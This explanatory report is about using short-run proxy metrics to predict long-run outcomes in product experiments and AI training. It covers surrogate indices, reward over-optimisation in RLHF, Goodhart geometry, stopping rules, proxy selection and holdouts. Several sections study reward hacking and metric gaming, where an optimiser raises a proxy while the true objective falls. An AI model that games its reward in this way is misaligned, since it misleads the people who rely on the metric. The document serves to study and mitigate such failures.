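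Plotting long-run effects against short-run effects and fitting a line brings back much of the confounding. Experiments usually have small effects, so chance accounts for much of the measured difference between groups. If the treated group happens to contain more people with free time, its viewing and retention will both look better. Sigerson and colleagues suggest checking for this with placebo experiments, in which analysts randomly reshuffle users between groups. The true effects are then all zero, but the plot still shows a strong relationship.

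Let V be the variance of the true short-run effects across experiments, N the variance of the noise in measuring them, and b − c the true slope. If the true effects average zero, the fitted line has a slope of about

((b − c)·V + b·N)/(V + N).

The estimated slope is a weighted average of the true slope and the confounded one. With b at 0.5, c at 0.1 and the noise variance N at four times the variance of the true effects, the estimate is 0.48, while the true slope is 0.4. Larger experiments reduce this error because they lower N, but running more experiments of the same size doesn't, because the weights stay the same.

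Sample splitting removes the bias without larger experiments. The company randomly divides the users in each experiment into two halves and measures the effects separately in each. A chance surplus of people with free time in one half says nothing about the other half. For one early measurement, Bibaut and colleagues estimate the slope as

(sum of s₁·y₂)/(sum of s₁·s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the short-run effects in the two halves, y₂ is the long-run effect in the second half, and each sum runs over all the experiments. On average, the noise cancels out of both sums. The top then grows with (b − c)·V and the bottom with V, so the ratio approaches the true slope as experiments accumulate.

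Dividing by s₁·s₂ keeps the noise in s₁ from flattening the slope. Fitting an ordinary line to y₂ and s₁ would remove the shared noise but not this flattening. Each half has twice the noise variance of the whole, so in the example the fitted slope would be 0.4/(1 + 8), or about 0.04.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends the idea to nonlinear relationships. Netflix now regularly uses a proxy learned from past experiments. It checked the proxy on 123 past tests before adopting it and has since computed it for 257 tests, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025).

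Most companies have far fewer suitable experiments. A company needs at least as many long-run experiments as there are measurements in the index, and more if the effects are small. Because teams stop obviously harmful tests early, the collection of past experiments also contains little evidence about harmful changes. A slope estimated from notification tests may be misleading when applied to ranking tests.

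Splitting removes confounding but doesn't reveal the direct effect of a new change. If direct effects are unrelated to short-run effects, they average out when the company fits the slope, but the next change can still have a large direct effect.

### Hidden causes and noisy measurements

Two papers from January 2026 address problems that arise when a company has no collection of past experiments. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with hidden causes, such as ability or motivation, that can't be measured directly but influence things that can. Its method uses two kinds of these indirect measurements. In a job-training study, one could be a test score from before the training, which reflects ability but can't be affected by the training. The other could be a later survey about job-search confidence, which reflects motivation but has no further influence on long-run earnings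 once early employment is known. With both, an analyst can separate the effect of early employment from that of ability and motivation.

Hung and Chen applied the method to Job Corps, a US training programme with experimental results available for comparison. Its estimates were close to those results in cases where the ordinary surrogate index was biased. Suitable variables are hard to find because the analyst has to argue that the survey answers have no effect of their own. The method also still assumes that the direct effect, d, is zero. No analysis can recover this effect when no dataset records both treatment and long-run outcome for the same people.

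Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, consider a company with many early measurements, such as clicks, purchases and session lengths. They treat each one as a noisy reading of something unobserved, such as satisfaction, through which the whole long-run effect passes. If there are k readings with independent noise of variance σₑ², and satisfaction has variance σₛ², the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by

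kσₛ²/(kσₛ² + σₑ²).

When the noise variance is four times the variance of satisfaction, the fitted slope is 20% of the true effect with one reading, 50% with four and 90% with 36. Noise therefore makes the slope too low, which is the opposite of the error caused by free time.

A common shortcut is to keep only the few measurements that seem to predict the outcome best. In simulations by Lal and colleagues, this worked worst when satisfaction had several separate parts, and it got worse with more measurements because some looked useful by chance. Ridge regression, which keeps every measurement but shrinks all the weights, performed much better. On the same California job-training data, its estimates improved as they included more quarters and more kinds of measurement. However, they used 16 to 32 quarters of data to predict employment in quarters 33 to 36, so they didn't have to forecast very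 far ahead.

If the measurements capture every part of satisfaction equally well, the estimate is too small but has the right sign. Otherwise the sign can be wrong too. Suppose a change adds 1 to long-run use through enjoyment and subtracts 1.2 through lost trust, for a true effect of −0.2. If the early data capture 90% of the first effect but only 30% of the second, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54. Clicks and viewing time probably reveal enjoyment better than they do trust, which may help explain why reversals are more common when a platform changes the quality of its content.

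### From testing a change to training a model

The error formula also applies to a model in training. Each new policy has a short-run effect on the proxy, and its long-run effect differs from the estimate by c·s − d. But the finding that reversals are rare applies to changes that product teams proposed for ordinary reasons. An optimiser searches for the policies that raise the proxy most, including those with a large s and a harmful d.

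Suppose a team has 20 possible changes and the true slope is 0.4, compared with a fitted slope of 0.5. Nineteen changes have a short-run effect of 0.03 and no direct effect, so each has an estimated benefit of 0.015 and a true benefit of 0.012. The other is the earlier example, with an estimate of 0.020 and a true effect of −0.014. If the team tests all 20, the early result has the wrong sign in only 5% of cases. If an optimiser picks the change with the highest estimate, it picks the harmful one every time. (The next section looks at how this gets worse as optimisation becomes stronger.)

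Sigerson and colleagues report a similar concern among platforms, which they call metric gaming. In past experiments, users who were active on day 7 may also have tended to be active on day 60. A team that learns this could send everyone a notification every seven days. The notification would raise activity on day 7 without creating the interest that used to keep people active until day 60. The fitted slope, though accurate for the earlier changes, would be wrong for this one. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, training on early ratings apparently weakened their link to good purchases in much the same way.

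*The Boston Globe* did optimise against predicted outcomes without obvious harm, but its system had few actions to choose from. In the second experiment, it could do nothing, send a thank-you email, or offer a gift card or one of four discounts. It had no way to make subscribers read more articles without also making them value the newspaper more. Yang and colleagues also kept assigning some offers at random, so they could update the rule for choosing offers if subscribers' behaviour changed. A chat assistant, by contrast, can produce any reply, including replies unlike anything in the data used to make the prediction.

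Long-run holdouts remain useful because they compare whole policies and don't depend on a fitted slope. A developer can keep some users on the previous model for several months and measure the total effect of the new one, including the direct effect d. But the result applies only to the model that was tested. The next round of training may raise the proxy in a different way, with a direct effect that no earlier holdout measured.

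## How far can a proxy be optimised before the objective suffers?

Mild optimisation of a proxy usually helps the objective, because developers choose proxies that tend to correlate with it. With stronger optimisation, the objective often peaks and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. In the last example, strong optimisation selected the one harmful change among 20.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this for language models in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold reward at first rose roughly in proportion to √K and later declined. K is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's replies have moved from those of the original model. Before the peak, doubling the gain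 in gold reward therefore took about four times the divergence.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work. Researchers found the same decline in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, sometimes before the end of the first pass through the training data. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slowed the decline, but each round helped less than the one before. Reward models that reason before scoring did better than others on validation tests, but often did worse when a policy was trained against them.

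Aouad and colleagues asked how far a developer can optimise with a given amount of preference data. For M comparisons, they derive that the achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. Tests of the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained at least 94% of the variation in peak gold reward in every setting, although a plain logarithm did about as well in several. If the gain is proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The tests selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model and used no human preferences.

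In these experiments, the preference labels came from the objective itself, sometimes with random noise. More data therefore brought the proxy closer to the objective, which would not happen with ratings collected too early.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the fall in the objective geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, weighting a visit t steps away by γᵗ. The policy's value is the sum of these weighted counts, each multiplied by its reward. A policy is then a point, a reward function is a direction, and the policy's value depends on how far the point lies in that direction.

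The points for all possible policies fill a convex region with flat sides. Its corners correspond to policies that never randomise. The sides reflect limits on behaviour, since no policy can take an action with negative probability. To compare two reward functions, Karwowski and colleagues remove the part of each that no policy can affect and measure the angle between what remains. When the angle is zero, the two functions rank all policies identically.

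In two dimensions, the region resembles a fenced field. The proxy is distance north, and the objective is distance in a direction 30° west of north. A walker who starts in the middle of the field and wants to get north as fast as possible goes due north, and each metre adds 0.87 metres to the objective. Then she reaches a straight fence that runs 20° north of due east. Her fastest way north is now along the fence, where each metre adds 0.34 to the proxy but subtracts 0.17 from the objective. After 4 metres north and 10 along the fence, the proxy has risen to 7.4, but the objective has fallen from 3.5, its value when she reached the fence, to 1.7.

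If the objective had been only 10° west of north, walking along the fence would have raised it too. The line at right angles to this fence points 20° west of north, so following the fence lowers the objective only if the objective lies further west than that. The danger grows with optimisation because the walker gains less on the proxy per metre along each later fence, and a smaller angle between the proxy and the objective is then enough to cause a fall.

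Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the objective. They generated small grids, trees and random problems with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. For each, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the objective and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy harder by gradually making the policy less random. The objective peaked and then fell in 19.3% of runs. Falls tended to be larger when the angle between the proxy and the objective was wider.

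Falls were also slightly larger with a longer horizon. In a separate set of random problems, the average fall on a fitted line rose from about 0.3% of the gap between the best and worst policies for γ near 0 to about 1% for γ near 1, though the correlation was very weak (0.07). None of these rates carry over to commercial systems, where neither the rewards nor the environments are random.

### Stopping before the fall

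Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping in time:

1. Choose θ, the largest angle that could plausibly separate the proxy from the objective.
2. Start with a policy that acts at random and work out its visit counts.
3. Find the next improvement, and divide the gain in proxy value by the distance between the old and new points.
4. If the result is below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction, stop and keep the old policy. Otherwise, take the step and repeat from step 3.

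In the field example, the proxy's direction has length 1, so the threshold is 0.5 if θ is 30°. The walker gains 1 per metre going north but only 0.34 per metre along the fence, which is below the threshold, so she stops at the fence. If θ is 10°, the threshold is 0.17 and she follows the fence.

The rule rests on a theorem about moving from any one policy to another. If the proxy gain per unit of distance is at least the threshold, the move doesn't lower performance on any objective within θ of the proxy. If the gain is below the threshold, the move lowers performance on at least one of these objectives. When gains per unit of distance shrink along the path, as they do for an optimiser that always takes the steepest route, the stopping point also has the best worst-case performance of any point on the path. For other optimisers, the rule may stop too early, but it still prevents a fall in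 performance on any of these objectives.

If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule can allow as much damage as ordinary training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive measure of the objective, such as expert judgement. For a delayed objective, this would mean waiting for outcomes. The rule also requires visit counts, and in a large system a developer can only estimate these from sample runs.

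In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also gave up an average of about 10% of the true reward in random problems, 20% in trees, 30% in ordinary grids and 44% in grids beside a cliff. Most runs would have had no fall without the rule, so much of this loss was unnecessary. Among the runs with a fall, a rough fitted line suggests that stopping early helped only when the fall exceeded about a fifth of the gap between the best and worst policies.

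A developer who reaches the stopping point could improve the proxy and continue optimising. Karwowski and colleagues outline a version of this in which the developer obtains a more accurate proxy, with a smaller angle θ, each time the rule would stop. They prove that it reaches the best policy if θ can shrink to zero, but they did not test it.

### Proxies that can never mislead

A stopping rule would be unnecessary if raising the proxy could never lower the objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy and an objective are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

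"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that a proxy is almost never unhackable, meaning that raising it can never lower the objective. If the set of policies contains some policy along with all small variations on it, the only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same value, which makes them useless, and those that rank all policies exactly as the objective does. To see why, picture the policies as points in a field, with the proxy rising in one direction and the objective in another. If the two directions differ by even 1°, a step almost at right angles to both can raise the proxy slightly while lowering the objective slightly.

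Restricting training to policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because that set still has volume. Restricting it to nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor perfect, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the objective than another. This changes if the robot can also randomise. Always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom half the time scores 1.5 on both measures. Always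 cleaning the attic and the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the objective, so the policy that is worse for the owner now scores higher on the proxy.

Training can adjust a language model's word probabilities continuously, so the result for a finite set of candidates doesn't apply. It could apply to a company choosing among a few finished models. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists. To check whether a particular proxy is unhackable, the company would need to know how the models rank on the objective.

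The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never encounter that pair or the two policies differ trivially on the objective. A hackable proxy may therefore be safe to optimise for a while, and the angle and the stopping rule are meant for this case.

### When the discount factors differ

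Both sets of results compare two reward functions at the same discount factor. They apply when a company measures total clicks over a year but cares about total satisfaction over that year. They don't directly apply to a proxy that counts the right reward over too short a horizon.

With two discount factors, every policy has two sets of visit counts, and therefore a different point in each of two regions. In the region for the shorter horizon, the objective usually has no fixed direction. Let γ be the proxy's discount factor, γₑ the objective's, and V a policy's value at γₑ. That policy's long-run value equals its value at γ under the reward

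r + (γₑ − γ) · V(next state).

V depends on the policy, so the direction changes as the policy does. Reward tweaking can hold V fixed at the best policy's value, which keeps that policy the best. But the stopping rule concerns the policies reached during optimisation, so it depends on the full ranking of policies.

Sometimes no fixed reward can reproduce the objective's ranking of policies under the proxy's discount factor. Suppose the objective's discount factor γₑ is 0.99 and the proxy's discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent reaches a workbench at step 1 or step 2, then either does a job for a reward of 1 or does nothing, and the episode ends. Arriving late and always doing the job is worth 0.98 under the objective, while arriving early and doing it 95% of the time is worth 0.94. At γ = 0.9, the values are 0.81 and 0.86, so the order is reversed. Policies that never do the job are all worth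 0 under the objective, so a substitute reward must also value them equally, which means it can't favour late arrival in itself. It can only change the reward for the job, and that can't put the two policies in the right order without reversing others.

The problem disappears if the state records the step. The developer can set the job's reward to 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 at step 1 and 1.1² = 1.21 at step 2, which gives exactly the objective's values. This is the same rescaling as in reward tweaking, and it works for any task of limited length. A fixed rewrite also exists if actions don't affect which state comes next, because each state then occurs at the same times under every policy and a single correction per state is enough.

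After such a rewrite, the objective is a direction again, so the earlier results apply. Suppose an agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 at each step, and no choice affects the others. If the proxy's discount factor is 0.9 and the objective's is 0.99, the angle between them is 15° for a 10-step episode and 50° for a 50-step one. The pair is also hackable. An agent that takes the reward only at steps 10 and 11 scores 0.66 on the proxy and 1.8 on the objective. Switching to taking it only at step 0 raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the objective score to 1.

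Yet optimising this proxy is harmless, because taking the 1 is always right. A developer who applied the stopping rule to the 50-step episode, using the exact angle of 50°, would give up about 46% of the possible improvement over random behaviour to prevent a fall in the objective that could never happen. A wide angle caused by discounting alone is therefore weak evidence of danger. The danger depends on whether early choices restrict later ones, as they did with the two seven-step routes.

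No rewrite can account for consequences after the episode ends, so the developer still has to predict those.

### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Developers more often limit optimisation with a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from a trusted one. In RLHF, this penalty is commonly based on the KL divergence. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the KL penalty with a method that only rewards randomness in the model's replies. Well-tuned training with the KL penalty stayed stable, while the other method was prone to over-optimisation. A divergence that is safe for one model may also be unsafe for another. In the same study, a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised badly at a divergence similar to those that caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion.

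With a penalty, the result also depends on how good the trusted policy is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that if the trusted policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the new policy close to it, while a weak penalty lets the new policy exploit the proxy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive a guarantee in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, building on work by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy reward and true reward in the situations the trusted policy encounters. Let P be the new policy's gain in average proxy reward, in standard deviations. Let D be the distance between the two policies' visit counts, which grows quickly when the new policy often does things the trusted one rarely did. (D² is the chi-squared divergence.) The true improvement, also in standard deviations,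 is then at least

ρP − √(1 − ρ²) · √(D² − P²).

Suppose ρ is 0.6 and P is 1. If D² is 1.25, the guaranteed improvement is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If D² is 2, it falls to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the same proxy gain could leave users worse off.

The result is positive exactly when P/D is greater than √(1 − ρ²). If ρ = cos θ, then √(1 − ρ²) = sin θ, so this is the same kind of condition as the stopping rule, with a different measure of distance. Both require the proxy to rise enough relative to the distance travelled.

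Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise this lower bound in five settings, including traffic control, pandemic response and RLHF. In the traffic setting, the proxy rewarded vehicle speed while the true reward concerned commuting time. Their policies had better worst-case results than those from the earlier penalty method and stayed competitive on true reward. The worst-case comparison favours their policies because it measures what they were trained to maximise. In the RLHF setting, averaging several reward models brought only limited improvement.

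The guarantee fails if the new policy does things the trusted one never did, because the correlation doesn't cover those. It also requires a value for ρ. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose one, so they tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result. A timescale mismatch adds another difficulty, because the formula uses one discount factor and compares rewards step by step. A developer would first have to divide a delayed outcome, such as a cancellation in June, among the steps that led to it.

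### Giving less weight to uncertain rewards

In another approach, the more uncertain a reward is, the less it counts in training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) measures this uncertainty by how much several value estimates disagree and how much annotators disagree about the reward. This discounting is unrelated to the discount factor γ.

Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than with standard methods. This is early evidence, because the tests used small grids and simulated robots, with three simulated annotators instead of people.

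The method assumes that a proxy's errors are larger where there is more disagreement. This is plausible when errors come from scarce data or ambiguous instructions, but much less so when everyone rates too early. A hundred customers who all wrongly believe that their new television has 8K resolution will agree with one another, so their ratings would keep nearly their full weight.

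## What do developers do to make a proxy they chose themselves more robust?

Developers usually choose the proxy and can change it, although stopping rules and penalties assume it is fixed. If customers rate a product too early to know whether it suits them, for example, the company can replace their ratings with another measure. But a company may also choose a proxy because it is easy to collect or makes the product look successful, and its own teams then learn how to raise it.

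In the earlier example of metric gaming from Sigerson and colleagues, a team sends notifications every seven days to raise activity on day 7. Suppose each extra percentage point on day 7 used to bring half a point on day 60. After a 4-point rise on day 7, the company would forecast a 2-point gain on day 60 that may never appear. The company could redefine the proxy to exclude visits that start from a notification. Teams may then find another way to raise the new proxy, so the company also needs to keep checking whether it leads to good decisions.

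### Choosing a proxy by the decisions it leads to

The proxy with the most accurate forecasts doesn't always lead to the best decisions. Suppose three changes a company tested in the past had long-run effects of 3, 1 and −2. Proxy A predicted 6, 2 and −4, while proxy B predicted 3, 1 and 0.5. B has the smaller average error, but it would have led the company to launch all three changes, for a total gain of 2. With A, the company would have launched only the two good ones and gained 4.

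A company with enough long-run experiments can score each candidate proxy by working out which past changes it would have launched using that proxy, then adding up their long-run effects. It should choose the proxy with one part of the data and score it on another, because otherwise a proxy can score well by matching the noise. Sigerson and colleagues note that this approach requires no assumptions about how the proxy causes the outcome.

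#### Sensitive or well aligned?

Two qualities of a proxy often conflict. A sensitive proxy responds clearly enough for an ordinary experiment to detect the change. A well-aligned proxy tends to rise when the long-run outcome rises. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two in one measure:

quality = ρ/√(1 + N/V).

Here ρ is the correlation, across experiments, between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true effect on the long-run outcome. V is the variance of the true effects on the proxy, and N is the variance of the noise in measuring them. N is inversely proportional to the number of users, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment.

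Suppose a video service can use either clicks, with a ρ of 0.5, or completed programmes, with a ρ of 0.8, as its proxy. With a million users, N/V is 0.25 for clicks and 4 for completed programmes, so clicks have the higher quality, at 0.45 compared with 0.36. With ten million users, the quality is 0.49 for clicks and 0.68 for completed programmes, so the service should switch to completed programmes.

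If effects follow a normal distribution and average zero, the measured effect on the proxy has the same sign as the true long-run effect with probability

1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π.

For the larger experiment, this gives 66% for clicks and 74% for completed programmes.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also use the formula to combine several proxies. It is the same calculation investors use to balance return against risk, so two proxies that carry much the same information don't both get a high weight. They first separate true effects from noise, because shared noise can make a proxy look much better aligned than it is. In one artificial example, the correlation is 0.2 between the true effects but about 0.53 between the measured effects.

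They tested the method on 307 past experiments from an industrial recommendation system, using three proxies chosen by experts. They fitted the weights on three quarters of the experiments and tested them on the remaining quarter, repeating this until each quarter had served as the test set. The agreement score is the number of experiments in which the proxy and the long-run metric both changed significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they changed in opposite directions, rescaled so that the maximum is 1.

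| Proxy | Share of experiments with a significant result | Agreement score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |
| Fixed combination, from an earlier method | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Combination adjusted to experiment size | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |

The adjusted combination had the best agreement score and quality, but its lead over the fixed one was modest. A proxy with a quality of 0.302 would have the right sign in only about 60% of experiments, including those with tiny effects. Nobody knows the true long-run effects, so the agreement score compares the proxy with another noisy measurement. The method also assumes that future experiments will resemble past ones, which may stop being true once teams know which metrics count.

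*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) optimises a proxy's sensitivity and its prediction of the long-run outcome together. A combination of metrics is Pareto optimal if no other combination improves one of these qualities without worsening the other. Several combinations can meet this condition, so the developer still has to decide how much sensitivity to give up for better prediction.

### Blending the proxy with the outcome

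Sometimes a company can measure the outcome it cares about during the experiment, but the effects are too small to detect reliably. A subscription service, for example, knows who has cancelled by the end of a test, but few changes affect cancellations much. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average of the two measured effects:

blend = a · (effect on proxy) + (1 − a) · (effect on outcome).

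The company launches the change if the blend is significantly above zero. For large enough experiments, the weights that bring the greatest expected gain in the outcome are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) · 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

The matrix Σ describes how true effects on the two metrics vary together across experiments, and Ω describes how the metrics vary together across users. Γ lists the covariance between each metric's true effects and the true effects on the outcome, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the threshold for significance. The company estimates Σ, Ω and Γ from past experiments and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. As n grows, the noise term 2Ω/n shrinks and the weight moves to the outcome.

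In Chou's simulations, true effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the proxy and 0.1 on the outcome, with a correlation of 0.8. The variance between users is 25 for the proxy and 16 for the outcome, with a covariance of 8, and z is 1.645. The table shows the expected total gain in the outcome from 100 experiments, calculated from these numbers with Chou's formulas. A company that knew every true effect would gain 3.99.

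| Users per group | Weight on proxy in the blend | Gain using outcome alone | Gain using proxy alone | Gain using blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 0.69 | 2.92 | 2.92 |
| 5,000 | 37% | 1.84 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| 20,000 | 11% | 3.07 | 3.18 | 3.48 |

In small experiments, the blend is hardly better than the proxy alone, but with 20,000 users per group it gains 9% more. The proxy has more influence on the blend than its weight suggests, because effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as effects on the outcome. Even with a weight of 11%, the proxy contributes slightly more than the outcome to the variation in the blend.

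If the company relies on the proxy alone, it also launches more useless changes as its experiments grow. It would launch a change that has no effect on the outcome 28% of the time with 1,000 users per group and 45% of the time with 20,000. The rate rises because larger tests detect smaller effects on the proxy, including those that do nothing for the outcome. With 20,000 users per group, the rate is 21% for the blend and 5% for the outcome alone. Chou's calculation leaves out the engineering time that such launches take and the difficulty they add to maintaining the product.

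A larger experiment can't make up for a proxy that correlates poorly with the outcome. If the correlation were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the proxy would detect a typical improvement in the outcome (one standard deviation) at most 77% of the time, however many users took part.

A company that sets a stricter significance threshold may rely more on the proxy, because a noisy outcome rarely passes it. With 5,000 users per group, raising z from 1.645 to 1.96 increases the proxy's best weight from 37% to 45%.

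Chou also finds that companies with a good proxy should run smaller experiments and more of them. In the numerical case, using the same number of users to run 400 experiments with 5,000 per group, instead of 100 with 20,000 per group, raises the expected gain from 3.5 to about 13. That assumes the company has 300 more ideas of the same quality and that their benefits add up. The company would also base more of its decisions on the proxy, so gaming would do more harm.

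Netflix applied the method to a programme in which clicks are the proxy and plays are the outcome. In 15 tests with 50 variants, about 60% of variants significantly affected clicks and about 25% significantly affected plays. At the typical size of 5 million users per group, the best weights were 52% on clicks and 48% on plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, all the weight went to clicks, and with 25 million, about 90% went to plays. The blend had the highest expected gain at every size, but Chou calculated these gains from the fitted model and did not measure them in later launches.

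The method works only if the company can measure the outcome before it decides, which rules out using a cancellation six months after the test. Clicks and plays also happen close together, so the Netflix results provide little evidence about outcomes that take months to appear.

### Learning at several timescales

A developer can also use long-run outcomes in training without giving up the plentiful short-run data. Rastogi and colleagues divide the policy into two levels. The fast level chooses each ranking or reply, and the slow level chooses what the fast level should aim for. Training has four steps:

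1. Record the system's actions, their short-run rewards and the probability with which it chose each action.
2. Use these records to train a small family of fast policies. The developer can train one policy for clicks and then adjust it in several ways, such as by ranking suspected clickbait lower. It can also train the policy with different weights on clicks, likes and purchases.
3. Assign these fast policies to users at random and record each user's long-run outcome, such as whether she returns the next week.
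4. Train the slow policy to choose the fast policy that works best for each kind of user.

In the last step, the slow policy π maximises the average of

π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/pᵢ · rᵢ,

where xᵢ describes user i, aᵢ is the fast policy she received, pᵢ is the probability of her receiving it, and rᵢ is her long-run outcome. Suppose there are two fast policies and each user has an equal chance of getting either. To estimate how well it would work to give everyone the clickbait filter, the calculation counts each user who had the filter twice and ignores the others. Once trained, the slow policy chooses first, and the fast policy it selects handles that user's requests until the next choice. With three or more levels, the developer repeats the procedure.

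The slow level has far less to learn than a system that must discover every ranking from monthly renewals. In Rastogi and colleagues' earlier example, this cut the number of long-run samples needed by about 98%. If ten short-run samples count as one long-run sample, the reduction is about 88%. In another small test, they used a task where the reward came after five steps. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, needed 10 to 62 times as many long-run samples as their method to do equally well.

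They also tested the method in three larger simulations. In one, a Llama-2-7B model held five-turn conversations with simulated users, who were either children or experts. The slow level decided whether to put 80% of the weight on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness, or the reverse. Another copy of the model rated each turn, and a 70-billion-parameter model judged whether the user would be satisfied with the whole conversation. Each fixed weighting suited only one kind of user. The learned slow policy, which chose between the two weightings, produced the highest overall satisfaction. Optimising for single turns allowed harmful replies that seemed acceptable individually but spoiled the conversation.

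In another simulation, a three-level system for recommending food was trained on 1,500 users and tested on 300 others. The fast level chose among ten assistants, each an expert in one cuisine. Every ten requests, the middle level set how varied the replies should be, and its reward represented the weekly return rate. The slowest level adjusted what the middle level aimed for. The least varied replies were the most relevant but led to a low return rate. Training all three levels gave the best long-run result, with little loss in relevance or the return rate.

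The last simulation used real viewing histories from KuaiRand, a dataset from a video service, with 7,829 users for training and 1,174 for testing. The slow level chose which group of videos to move up each user's ranking. It kept the simulated return rate high as the number of groups rose from two to five, but it lost some clicks.

In their tests, Rastogi and colleagues either wrote the rules for how recommendations affected long-run satisfaction or had a language model judge that satisfaction. The tests therefore show that the method can learn such rules, but not that real users follow them. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that suitable public data is lacking and say they have begun working with companies. They also assume that earlier recommendations don't affect a user's situation, although a real feed may change people's tastes.

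The slow level can choose only among the fast policies the developer has built, which makes it harder for the system to raise the long-run score in unexpected ways. But if all of those policies make users dependent on the service, the slow level will still choose the one that scores best. The weekly return rate may also be a poor objective, since some people would be better off using the service less.

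### Holdouts, blocking metrics and retirement

Even a carefully chosen proxy can stop working, so companies also need checks that don't depend on it. A long-run holdout is the most direct check, but it can miss small effects. Suppose a service with 10 million subscribers keeps 1% of them on the old version, and 80% of subscribers renew. The holdout would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.35 percentage points in the renewal rate. A change of 0.2 points would often go unnoticed, even though it would mean 20,000 subscribers.

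The holdout also keeps 100,000 people from using improvements, and engineers have to maintain the old version. Sigerson and colleagues add that many holdouts compare the old version with one that keeps changing, so the company learns the combined effect of the changes but not which ones caused it. Workshop participants thought a few long experiments were often worth running despite these drawbacks, because even one can show how well a proxy predicts the long-term outcome.

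A company can also track secondary metrics, such as complaints or false statements, and refuse to launch a change that makes any of them significantly worse. This catches harm that the main proxy leaves out, if the company measures it. The main drawback is false alarms. With 20 independent metrics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a harmless change has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 1% reduces this chance to 18%, but the company will then miss more real harm.

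Developers also need to revalidate proxies as the product changes. In Chou's numerical case with 5,000 users per group, suppose teams learn to raise the proxy without helping the outcome, and the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If the company keeps the old weights, its expected gain from 100 experiments falls from 3.21 to 1.98. Re-estimating the weights cuts the proxy's weight to 9% and raises the expected gain to 2.26.

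To revalidate a proxy for a delayed outcome, a company has to keep some experiments running for months after it has made its decision. Choosing these experiments at random would make them more representative than the long tests companies usually run, but it would leave some users with changes that already look harmful.

If the forecasts keep failing, the company should retire the proxy. It could decide in advance when to do so, for example if average long-run gains fall below half of what the proxy predicted. Otherwise, teams whose results look good on the proxy have a reason to argue for keeping it. Retiring the proxy makes new results harder to compare with old ones, and the replacement needs its own long-run tests.

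A company can stop using a proxy as a training reward but keep collecting it. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so staff can still use it to find bad replies even if they no longer train on it. Simple proxies make problems easier to trace. Workshop participants preferred them to elaborate predictions partly because managers want to know why a number changed. For example, a simple breakdown would show if activity rose only among people who had just received a notification.

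### OpenAI's changes after April 2025

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight, but it didn't explain how it would measure satisfaction or how long it would wait before asking users about it. It also promised to let more users test models before launch and to give people more control over ChatGPT's personality.

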